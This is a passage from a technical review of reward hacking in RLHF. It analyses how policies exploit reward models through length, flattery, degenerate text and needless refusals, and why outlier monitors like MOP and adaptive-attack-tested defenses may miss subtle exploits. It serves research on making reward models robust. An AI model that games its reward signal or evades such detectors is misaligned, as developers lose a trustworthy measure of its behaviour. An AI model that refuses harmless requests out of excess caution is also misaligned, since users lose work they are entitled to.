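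If the codes follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold. With 128 numbers per code, D² averages 128 for the starting policy and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of its responses. The warning statistic, MOP, is the share of the trained policy's responses beyond such a threshold, so an unchanged policy should score about 1%. In the experiments, MOP stayed low early in training against ordinary reward models, then rose sharply.

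The 1% figure is approximate in practice. To make the codes look normally distributed, the researchers discard the starting policy's most unusual responses before estimating m and Σ. This shrinks Σ, so ordinary responses cross the threshold more easily. They also transform the codes so that outliers stand out more.

The pattern held for four base models and prompts from 15 datasets. It didn't hold in the hidden states of ordinary reward models, where many outliers were normal responses. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to compression, which makes unusual responses easy to see in the resulting code. They also subtract the distance from the policy's reward during training. This improved results further, but it changes the policy's objective rather than the reward model.

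The researchers used GPT-4 to decide which responses were hacked, asking whether each one repeated itself heavily, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed from the question. They did not ask about flattery, confident errors or padding with new material. The results are therefore good evidence that blatantly degenerate responses become outliers, but little evidence that subtler ones do.

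The statistic is also computed on one response at a time, so it would probably miss exploits whose harm comes from repetition, such as opening most replies with "Okay". Distance measures any change, good or bad, so a policy that improved a lot might also move away from its starting point.

A low MOP is weaker evidence that a policy isn't exploiting its reward model when the policy was trained on InfoRM itself, because the same code is used to compute the reward and to check for outliers. If compression has removed the information that separates a subtly wrong answer from a right one, the two get nearly the same code, so the wrong answer scores well and isn't flagged as an outlier. MOP is more convincing as a check on a policy trained against a different reward model. Miao and colleagues tested this by stopping training against an ordinary reward model when MOP indicated exploitation, and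 the resulting Llama 2 policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

### GRM and the language-model head

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), from the same year as the first InfoRM paper, regularizes the hidden states in nearly the opposite way. It starts from the problem that, in the usual training method, the new layer that outputs the score has random initial weights. Early in training, this layer sends poor gradients back into the network, which can damage features that the language model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains.

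Their method, GRM, keeps the word-predicting layer (the language-model head) next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and the loss combines their tasks:

L = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

In the version that worked best, the text-generation loss is

−log σ(b × log π(y⁺ | x))

where σ is now the logistic function, π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to the preferred response, and b is a constant. A response of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so its log-probability is a large negative number and the loss is close to −b log π. This is essentially ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The hidden states have to remain good enough to write those responses, which stops the network from reducing them to the few features that best separate the training pairs.

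Yang and colleagues derived the loss from a game in which the reward model minimizes its preference loss plus the highest KL-penalized score any policy could get from it. The best such policy has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the game into the Bradley-Terry loss plus two text-generation losses on that policy. In the derivation, the reward model completely determines this policy. In GRM, however, the language-model head is a separate layer that only shares hidden states with the reward head, so it isn't the policy that best exploits the scores. The derivation is therefore better read as a motivation for the loss than as a guarantee that GRM resists such a policy.

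The table shows preference accuracy in percent for reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, so accuracy on the other two sets measures generalization.

| Test set | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
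| HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 73.0 |

GRM's lead is larger on unfamiliar data, and on each test set it grows when training data are scarce. Training only a new head on the language model's unchanged features gave the worst results, 63.8% on Unified-Feedback with 400,000 pairs. The features therefore need to adapt to the task, but within limits.

Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran best-of-n with n up to 405 (5 nats of KL divergence). With the larger proxies, built on Mistral 7B, GRM's selections reached a gold score of about 1.5, while the ordinary proxy's reached only 0.5. Some other proxies' gold scores leveled off or fell beyond 4 nats. Under PPO, the baselines' gold scores started to fall early, while GRM's kept rising. With a quarter of the labels reversed,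 GRM still peaked above 1.0 and declined little afterward.

These are good results for a change that takes so little extra compute. However, PPO ran for only one pass through 20,000 examples, so a later decline is possible. The gold model was itself a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and any error it shared with the Mistral proxies would not show up as hacking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that randomly reversed labels may not resemble real annotation errors. More recently, a 3-billion-parameter model from the GRM family failed on most of the pairs in which Liu, Bo and colleagues had removed an answer's caveats, so GRM's better generalization does not extend to every kind of flaw.

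GRM also complicates the usual explanation for InfoRM. InfoRM squeezes information out before scoring, and GRM makes the network hold on to information that scoring doesn't need. Yet the two produced similar gains in similar simulations, including with a quarter of the labels reversed. A small representation therefore can't be the only thing that protects a reward model. What they have in common is that both make it harder for the network to reshape itself around a limited and noisy set of pairs. That would explain why both help with reversed labels and why GRM helps most when data are scarce. (Other regularizers act on the output instead, for example by pushing the scores in each batch to sum to zero.)

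### Splitting the code and editing the head

CausalRM, a method from January 2026, divides the latent code into two parts, one meant for the causal features that should determine the score and the other for non-causal features. Crome makes the same distinction when it builds counterfactual pairs. CausalRM's tests target length and sycophancy.

Preference labels alone can't determine which features belong in which part of any such split. If annotators reward both accuracy and flattery, both predict the label, and a loss that moves everything predictive into the causal part will move flattery there too. Separating them requires something more, such as an assumption about how the features arise or data in which flattery and quality don't always occur together. Researchers also already knew about length and sycophancy biases, so good results on them wouldn't show that the split catches unknown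 exploits.

HARVE, from the paper by Liu, Bo and colleagues that introduced RewardHackBench, edits the reward head to remove directions in the hidden states that are tied to hacking.

The arithmetic of removing a direction is simple for a head that takes a weighted sum. Let the score be w · h, where h is the hidden state and w holds the weights. To remove a direction v of length 1, replace w with

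w′ = w − (w · v) v

Once the component of the reward head w along v is removed, moving the hidden state h along v no longer changes the score. In an invented two-dimensional example, w = (1, 0.5) and v = (0, 1), so the edited head is w′ = (1, 0). If removing the caveats from an answer shifts h by (−0.2, 1), the score rises by 0.3 under the original head but falls by 0.2 under the edited one.

But a real improvement may also move along v. If a clearer explanation shifts h by (−0.1, 0.6), the original head raises its score by 0.2, while the edited head lowers its score by 0.1. The harm from an edit depends on how cleanly the direction separates flaws from qualities, and a direction estimated from planted flaws may be a worse fit for the flaws that a policy discovers. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited reward model, and no fixed set of pairs can imitate a policy's search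 along all the directions that the edit leaves in place.

### When a spurious feature predicts preferences

A bottleneck discards information that doesn't help predict the preference labels. The argument for compression assumes that exploits rely on this information. But if annotators favored longer answers, length helps predict the labels, so the bottleneck can keep it and a policy can still exploit it.

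The table below extends the earlier example. Each row is a code that records one fact about a pair, and the last two columns give the bottleneck objective, I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y), in bits. The win rates are invented.

| The code records | Information about the preference | Other information about the text | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose first word is earlier in the alphabet (wins 50%) | 0 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
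| Which response is more accurate (wins 70%) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Which response is longer (wins 80%) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The bottleneck discards the alphabetical fact at any positive β. At β = 0.2 it also discards accuracy but keeps length. These values of β don't correspond to InfoRM's, which apply to a different upper bound. Stronger compression removes the weakest predictors first, and a spurious feature can be a stronger predictor than a real quality. The policy would then train on a reward model that measures length well and accuracy poorly.

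Compression can remove length from the code when annotators like detail, detailed answers tend to be long, and length has no effect of its own. Once the code records detail, length adds no information about the preference, and keeping it would only increase the compression penalty. Miao and colleagues describe length bias in roughly this way, with people caring about detail rather than length itself. But compression removes length only if the network can recognize detail well. If its estimate is poor, length still helps predict the label, so the code may keep it.

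Miao and colleagues' main evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information is that, on about a dozen datasets, policies trained on it wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. This is consistent with filtering but doesn't demonstrate it. The KL term also discourages extreme codes, so InfoRM might still reward length, but give less credit for each further increase. Measuring how InfoRM's score changes when an answer gets longer without getting better would separate these explanations.

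RM-Bench comes closer to such a measurement, because it tests whether a reward model favors substance over style. On the four base models, InfoRM's accuracy there exceeded the ordinary reward model's by only 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, compared with 3.8, 2.2, 2.1 and 1.2 points on RewardBench. If the bottleneck mainly removed a preference for style, the gain should have been largest on RM-Bench.

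The results on harmlessness prompts point the same way. The less harmful response is labeled as preferred there, so a refusal often predicts the preference, whether or not the request warranted one. A bottleneck is not trained to discard such a feature, and InfoRM's hacking persisted on harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 counted excessive caution as a form of hacking. Miao and colleagues show examples where InfoRM reduced needless refusals, so the compression helped somewhat. The link between the labels and the remaining hacking is an inference, because neither InfoRM paper breaks down the hacked responses by type.

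In simulations with randomly reversed labels, InfoRM and GRM clearly reduce memorization of noise, but these simulations don't test whether the methods remove the consistent signal that a bias shared by all annotators would create. GRM has no mechanism for removing such a signal either. Its 2-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs from 38.0% to 42.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

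Compression could even remove information that would expose an exploit. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor relied on information in the activations that the score discards. If some of that information does little to predict preferences in the training data, a bottleneck will push the model to discard it. InfoRM's outlier results suggest that enough survives to detect at least blatant failures.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues planted a fixed phrase at the start of some preferred responses. Training InfoRM on their data at several values of β would directly test whether stronger compression removes the phrase or keeps it and drops something useful. Under the bottleneck objective, the model should keep the phrase as long as the phrase predicts the label well enough to outweigh the compression penalty.

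## Margins, calibration and the scale of scores

InfoRM and GRM change the hidden states from which a reward model computes its scores. Other methods work on the scores themselves, through their margin, scale and calibration. The margin is the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses in a pair. Scale is how widely the scores spread overall. A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often annotators agree with it. For example, among pairs where the Bradley-Terry formula gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response about 73% of the time.

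If a reward model scores one response 1 point above the other in each of a large group of pairs, and annotators agree with it 73% of the time, the model is calibrated on these pairs, because the formula also gives 73%. Doubling every score raises the gap to 2 and the implied probability to 88%. Annotators still agree 73% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 15 points, even though its rankings and preference accuracy haven't changed.

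### What the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, as they usually do, the constant can also differ between prompts. For example, adding 10 to all scores for one prompt and subtracting 10 from all scores for another wouldn't change the loss. A reward model can therefore score a poor answer to the first prompt above a good answer to the second.

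These shifts are harmless in ordinary policy training. The constant cancels in the KL-penalized optimum because the probabilities are rescaled separately for each prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average score. The shifts matter when a developer applies one cutoff score to all prompts, or multiplies the score by something else, as Beigi and colleagues do with their Auditor.

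The loss does depend on the scale of the scores. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, in which case the data are called separable, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. For two pairs with margins of 1 and 2, the average loss is 0.22. It falls to 0.07 if the scores double and to about 0.00002 if they grow tenfold. No finite set of scores minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as it runs.

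Disagreement among annotators normally stops the score gap from growing. If the model can't tell the pairs in some group apart, and annotators side with its choice 75% of the time, the loss for that group is lowest when the gap is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. But a network with billions of parameters can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones, which makes the data separable again and lets the gaps keep growing.

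In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out what the scale means when the model doesn't memorize. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread. The Bradley-Terry formula follows from these assumptions. A score gap of 1 is therefore relative to how much annotators disagree. If annotators were more consistent, the same difference in quality would produce a wider score gap, and a developer who kept β fixed would get a more aggressively optimized policy.

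Sun and colleagues also prove that a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true gaps, though it recovers wide gaps much less precisely than narrow ones. Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.505 changes the gap by 0.02, but moving it from 0.99 to 0.995 changes it by 0.7. They recommend that developers compare responses of fairly similar quality. For the same reason, preference data provide very little information about how far above the rest an extreme response should score, and exploits tend to be found among extreme responses.

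### How scale changes the policy

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then normalizes. Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.0001 of the starting policy's output and scores 5, while every other response scores 0. With β at 1, the exploit's weight before normalization is 0.0001 × e⁵, or 0.0148, against 0.9999 for everything else. The table shows the effect of changing only the scale of the scores.

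| Scores multiplied by | β with the same effect | Exploit's share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 99.7% |

Preference accuracy is the same in every row. If longer training doubled a reward model's scores, a policy trained with the old β would go from writing the exploit in about one in 70 responses to writing it in more than two thirds of them.

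Developers can correct a uniform change in scale by adjusting β or by normalizing the scores, which Razin and colleagues describe as common practice. Neither step helps with an exploit that scores far above ordinary responses. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the exploit scores 5 above their average, it is still 5 standard deviations above the average after normalization. A method that shrinks only the outliers can reduce this gap relative to the spread of ordinary scores, which changing β can't do.

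The size of the gap matters less in GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is an exploit and the other seven tie, its normalized advantage is √7, about 2.6, whether it scores 0.1 or 10 points above them. If the other seven scores differ, a wider gap raises the advantage, but never above √7. GRPO already limits the effect of extreme scores, but it also magnifies tiny differences.

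### Sum-to-zero regularization

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization mainly to the hidden states' norms, meaning the lengths of these vectors. A reward head usually multiplies the hidden state h by a vector of weights w, so the score is

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose ‖w‖ is 1 and cos θ is 0.2 for two responses. If their hidden states have norms of 10 and 40, they score 2 and 8, although both point equally well in the direction that the head rewards. Hong, Lee and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training makes these norms spread out excessively. That fits the behavior of the loss on separable data, since a longer hidden state is one way to widen a gap.

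*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pair's influence on training grows with both the model's error and the distance between the two responses' representations. For the head's weights, the update is the error multiplied by the difference between the two hidden states. If two pairs have the same margin but the hidden states in one are ten times further apart, that pair moves the weights ten times as much, even if the difference in quality is the same.

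Hong, Lee and colleagues' remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. The penalty restricts the shift that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. It doesn't limit scale directly, because a batch with scores of 10 and −10 also sums to zero. The ordinary loss treats a pair with scores of 12 and 10 and a pair with −3 and −5 like a pair with 1 and −1, since the margin is always 2, but the first pair adds 22 to the batch's sum and the second subtracts 8. Batches mix pairs at random, so the only reliable way to keep the sums near zero is to center each pair near zero. A score of 12 usually requires a hidden state with a larger norm than a score of 1 does, which is probably how the penalty limits the norms.

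They tested BSR on all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses, where familiar means similar to the training data. The scenarios with unfamiliar responses are closest to policy training, because the policy's responses drift away from the training data while the prompts may stay similar. BSR was consistently more robust than the plain Bradley-Terry loss on unfamiliar inputs, and policies trained on BSR reward models agreed better with the gold reward.

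With better data, 8-billion-parameter reward models trained with BSR beat the best existing models of that size by more than 5% on difficult preference prediction tasks. Hong, Lee and colleagues also trained policies against such models with RLOO, the algorithm that Bukharin and colleagues used for their adversary. On AlpacaEval 2, the responses were 40% shorter and the win rate was 7% higher. Language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so this result is good evidence that the policy relied less on length.

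The evidence that uneven norms are the main cause of overoptimization is weaker. BSR reduced the spread of the norms and improved the policies, but it also changed the scores in other ways, any of which could explain the improvement. InfoRM and GRM delayed overoptimization too, without targeting the norms. An AlpacaEval result at the end of training doesn't show how much longer a policy could have trained before its quality fell.

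### Adaptive margins

Margin methods pull in the other direction, because they ask the model to widen certain gaps. They subtract a required margin M inside the loss:

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − M)

where σ is the logistic function, y⁺ the better response and y⁻ the worse one. A pair with a current margin of m then has a weight of σ(M − m) in the update. At m = 1 the weight is 0.27 without a required margin and 0.73 with M = 2. The purpose is to teach the model how much better one response is, in addition to which one is better. Calibration suffers by design, since the model learns to add M to the gap that the annotators' agreement would justify.

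In an early method for setting reward margins, from *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), GPT-4 graded how strongly it favored the preferred response in each pair, from "Distinctly Superior" to "Negligibly Better/Unsure". Training with margins based on these grades raised accuracy on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless test data from 60.8% to 61.7%.

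Qin and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no grades. It uses the average margin in the current batch as the required margin, and applies it only to pairs below that average. In a batch with margins of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2, so the weight of the first pair rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and that of the second from 0.27 to 0.73. This seems to make wrong labels more harmful, although Qin and colleagues argue that margins help the model cope with noisy labels. If the model correctly scores a "rejected" response in this batch 2 points higher, the margin is −2, and the pair's weight rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The required margin also rises as the scores spread, which further pushes the scale up.

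Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, set the margin differently for each pair, using the reward model's own ability to predict text. Their reward model scores replies by chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. The margin is

M = L(y⁻) − L(y⁺)

where L is the text-generation loss on a response, which is low when the language-model head finds the response likely. M is positive if the head finds the preferred response likelier than the rejected one, and the model then has to separate them widely. If the head finds the rejected response likelier, M is negative and the pair counts for less. With a current margin of 0, a pair with M = 2 has a weight of 0.88 and one with M = −2 has a weight of 0.12. Fang and colleagues treat disagreement between the head and the annotators as a sign that the label may be unreliable. To keep the head's judgment sound, they train it on text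 generation at the same time, as GRM does.

This protects against wrong labels, but it also gives less weight to some of the pairs that matter most for preventing exploitation. A fluent, conventional answer with a serious error is likely text, so the head may score it above the correct answer. The pair would then lose influence even though it contains a useful hard negative. The loss as printed also sums over all the words in a response. Unless the code averages it, the longer of two responses will usually have the higher loss, and the required margin will reflect length as much as quality.

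Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play responses. The full method also trains the reward model on new pairs that it labels with confidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone. They trained policies with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use the size of the scores, so the experiment doesn't test how wider margins affect a policy that maximizes the scores.

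### Capping the gap

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, changed the loss so that the best gap on a training pair is finite. Their reward model, ICRM, first reads N example pairs that show whose preferences to follow, and then gives each response two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair, these determine a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities between 0 and 1. Its mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability,

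μ = σ(u⁺ − u⁻)

and the two confidence values determine how tightly it concentrates around μ. The loss has two terms. The first falls as the distribution moves towards certainty that annotators prefer y⁺. The second is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, multiplied by λ/N, and it grows as the model becomes more certain.

Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the two terms balance at a single point. With a uniform prior, their formula for μ simplifies to a best gap of

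u⁺ − u⁻ = log(1 + N/λ)

The gap is 0.69 for N/λ = 1, a preference probability of 67%. It is 2.4 (92%) for N/λ = 10, and 4.4 (99%) for eight examples with λ = 0.1. On separable data the ordinary loss would push the same gap towards infinity. A developer could get a similar cap with the Bradley-Terry loss by assuming that each label has, for example, a 92% chance of being right.

The theorem limits the gap on each training pair, assuming the model can choose μ and the concentration freely for every pair. It does not limit the scores of responses unlike anything in the data, which are the scores a policy would exploit. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's claim that the reward model is guaranteed not to overoptimize.

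An ablation shows that the KL term does have an effect. The researchers varied the share of example pairs with reversed preferences from none to all, and compared it with the share of test pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model that also read examples, 0.25 for ICRM without the KL term and 0.10 for ICRM with it. They call this gap a calibration error, but it measures how well the model follows a mixture of preferences, not how often its stated probabilities are right.

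They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on math problems with GRPO. Its accuracy on a 500-problem test was 53.8% with ICRM at λ = 0.1 and 50.2% at λ = 0.5, which compresses the gaps more. It was 51.4% with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answer. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

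For this experiment they used a reward of softplus(s) × u, where softplus maps s to a positive number. The product brings back the problem of shifts, because the loss doesn't determine where zero lies on the utility scale. Suppose two responses have utilities u of 1 and 0.8 and confidence factors softplus(s) of 1 and 2. Their rewards are 1 and 1.6, so the second ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both utilities leaves the first loss term and the KL term unchanged, but the rewards become −2 and −4.4, so the first ranks higher.

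### Scores that are too close together

Narrow gaps have a cost of their own. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores among the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time at least tenfold. The bound applies to improvement in both the reward model's score and true quality, however accurate the reward model is.

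When a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and trains without a KL penalty, each update depends on how far each response's score is from the average. Halving the gap between the two scores therefore halves the speed of learning. A reward model that always scores the better response 0.001 higher has perfect accuracy, but the policy trained on it barely changes.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to generate. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one excellent response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. That model is contrived, and the proof assumes exact gradients and a very simple policy, so the theorem shows that this can happen but not how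 common it is.

They also tested this on ordinary language models, using the five reward models they had trained on different mixtures of pairs and a sixth that was perfectly accurate. They made the sixth by compressing the gold reward's differences without changing any ranking. After normalization, its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Those five were far less accurate but produced faster gains in gold reward. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, some did better than training directly on the gold reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

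Across the five trained reward models and the compressed one, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training, and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, after one pass. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation with the gold reward gain to 0.94. A policy learns faster from a reward model with high variance, but it also picks up the model's errors faster. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward didn't rise to match. Gold reward also leveled off sooner when policies were optimized against the trained reward models than against the gold reward itself, and could then fall.

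This complicates any method that compresses scores. Shrinking every gap by the same factor slows down exploitation and useful learning alike. A developer needs a reward model that keeps ordinary responses well apart without giving extreme scores to strange ones. Accuracy and total variance together don't measure this, because an exploit that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 responses barely affects either. In the worked example, the exploit's 5-point lead adds only 0.0025 to the variance.

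### What calibration says about exploits

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots instead of on preference pairs. A language model inferred from the users' next messages how satisfied they were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The reward model learned the probability of each level and returns the expected rating, so its scores stay within that range. Because the ratings are absolute, they also fix the shift in scores that preference pairs leave undetermined. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, the model was better than reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss at separating responses that users liked from those they disliked.

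Peng and colleagues also measured the model's calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, on the RM-Bench comparisons in which both responses have the same style. The error was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Large margins were a good sign of correctness. About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and accuracy on these was 87%.

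Before measuring the error, they converted each margin d into a confidence with

σ(a × d + b)

and fitted a and b on half of the pairs. This is a standard correction, but it removes the effect of scale. If every score doubled, the fitted a would halve and the calibration error would stay the same, even though a policy trained with the same β could go from 1.5% exploits to 69%. The figure therefore shows that larger margins go with higher accuracy in a regular way. It doesn't show that the raw scores have the right size for training a policy.

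A low calibration error doesn't rule out exploits either, because rare exploits barely affect it, just as they barely affect preference accuracy. An exploit that makes up 1 in 1,000 responses appears in about 0.2% of random pairs. Even if the reward model prefers the exploit with 99% confidence and is wrong every time, these pairs can add at most about 0.2 percentage points to the calibration error, which is small compared with the 2.76% that counts as a good result.

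A more informative check would look only at wide margins between the policy's own highest-scoring responses. A gap of 5 implies that people prefer the higher-scoring response 99.3% of the time. If judges shown 100 such pairs agreed with the reward model on only 80, its scores in that range would be badly inflated, whatever its average calibration. Bai and colleagues found that reward models became less robust at high scores, which suggests that the inflation is worst there. Peng and colleagues' policy training wouldn't reveal it, since they used direct preference optimization on the best and worst of eight responses. They chose that method because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is hard to stabilize.

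### Whether only the ordering matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the same response on top. They make this claim for methods that sample responses and choose among them, and for those it is correct. Best-of-n, for example, picks the same response whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues use the argument to justify a simpler reward model, a classifier trained to predict, for each response separately, whether it won or lost its comparison.

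The claim doesn't hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where doubling the scores preserves their order but turns a rare exploit into a common one. An order-preserving transformation can also make an exploit rarer. If it compresses the exploit's lead from 5 points to 2, with β at 1, the exploit's share falls from 1.5% to 0.07%.

The protection lasts only while optimization is mild. The exploit makes up half of the policy's output when its lead divided by β reaches log 9,999, or 9.2, which happens at β = 0.54 for a lead of 5 and at β = 0.22 for a lead of 2. If the transformation shrinks the useful gaps between ordinary responses by the same factor as the exploit's lead, the developer has to lower β by that factor to get the same improvement from the policy, and the exploit comes back. Compressing only the top of the range avoids this, but the policy will still converge on the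 highest-scoring response if β is low enough.

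## What research on classifiers predicts

A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss is in effect a classifier that predicts which of two responses was preferred. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect image classifiers from inputs designed to fool them. Their results suggest what to expect from the methods for protecting reward models, most of which are only a few years old.

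An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of a photograph that a network labels as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the network labels it as guacamole with 99% confidence. Attackers find such changes with gradient descent, the method used to train the network, but they adjust the image instead of the weights and try to raise the loss rather than lower it.

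### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a training objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than 8 of 256 brightness levels. The inner maximization finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimization trains the network on the altered images. If the loss on these is small for every image, no attack within S can succeed.

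Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the loss, pulled back any pixel that had gone past the limit, and repeated. Searches from 100,000 random starting points around an image ended at similar losses, which suggested that gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much higher one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 46% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

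Adv-RM has the same min-max structure. Training the adversary approximates the inner maximization, and retraining the reward model is the outer minimization. But Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks on the training images as the network changed, while Bukharin and colleagues ran only two rounds of training the adversary and retraining the reward model.

### Attacks designed for the defense

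Most other defenses from that period failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a major conference had just accepted. Seven made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step with no derivative or by randomizing the input. This stopped the usual attacks without removing the network's errors. Attacks designed to work around the broken gradients defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' network, which did not rely on this effect, kept 47% accuracy.

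Defenders then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the particular defense. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried such tests. They concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated because each defense needed its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) later automated part of the process by searching over components of earlier attacks. Against 10 of 24 defended models, this search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard test did.

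In his talk, Carlini shows how easily a defense can fail. One published defense had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, and its accuracy was even higher under its designers' own attack. He changed one character of their code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attackers evaded all ten of the detection methods for image classifiers that Carlini and Wagner tested in an early study. If reward models behave in the same way, one that withstands the attack it trained on will often fail against an attack designed for the retrained model. Bukharin and colleagues' final test was only another run of the same adversary. Beigi and colleagues' frozen Auditor would likewise often fail against an attack designed for it.

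Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has stalled, and two of them apply here. First, random sampling should not find errors that a directed search misses, so if best-of-n sampling turns up bad responses that an adversary trained by reinforcement learning didn't find, the adversary probably got stuck. Second, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, so an adversary that can write anything and still never succeeds may have stalled. The second inference is weaker for reward models, because an attacker with unlimited freedom over an image can replace it with a picture of something else, while a response has to stay bad to count as an exploit.

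### Robustness to one kind of change

In their adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues limited how much the attacker could change each pixel. Athalye and colleagues point out that such training gives only limited robustness when the attacker is limited in another way, such as by the total change over the whole image. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI, says that robustness to small pixel changes can also trade off against robustness to spatial changes such as rotation. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists poor transfer between types of attack among the main weaknesses of adversarial training, along with poor scaling and lower accuracy on ordinary images.

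A reward model trained to reject gibberish should therefore still be vulnerable to flattery, unless the two errors have a common cause. Research on image classifiers is a poor guide to how often reward model errors share a cause. The pixel changes that fool these classifiers are meaningless to people, whereas several exploits of reward models, such as padding and heavy formatting, could all come from one preference for answers that look thorough.

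### The need for more data

Robust classification can also take far more data than ordinary classification. Suppose each example has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single feature is little help in telling the classes apart, but the noise cancels when a classifier adds up many features. The classifier weights each feature by its average value in the training examples, after flipping the signs of the examples from the second class.

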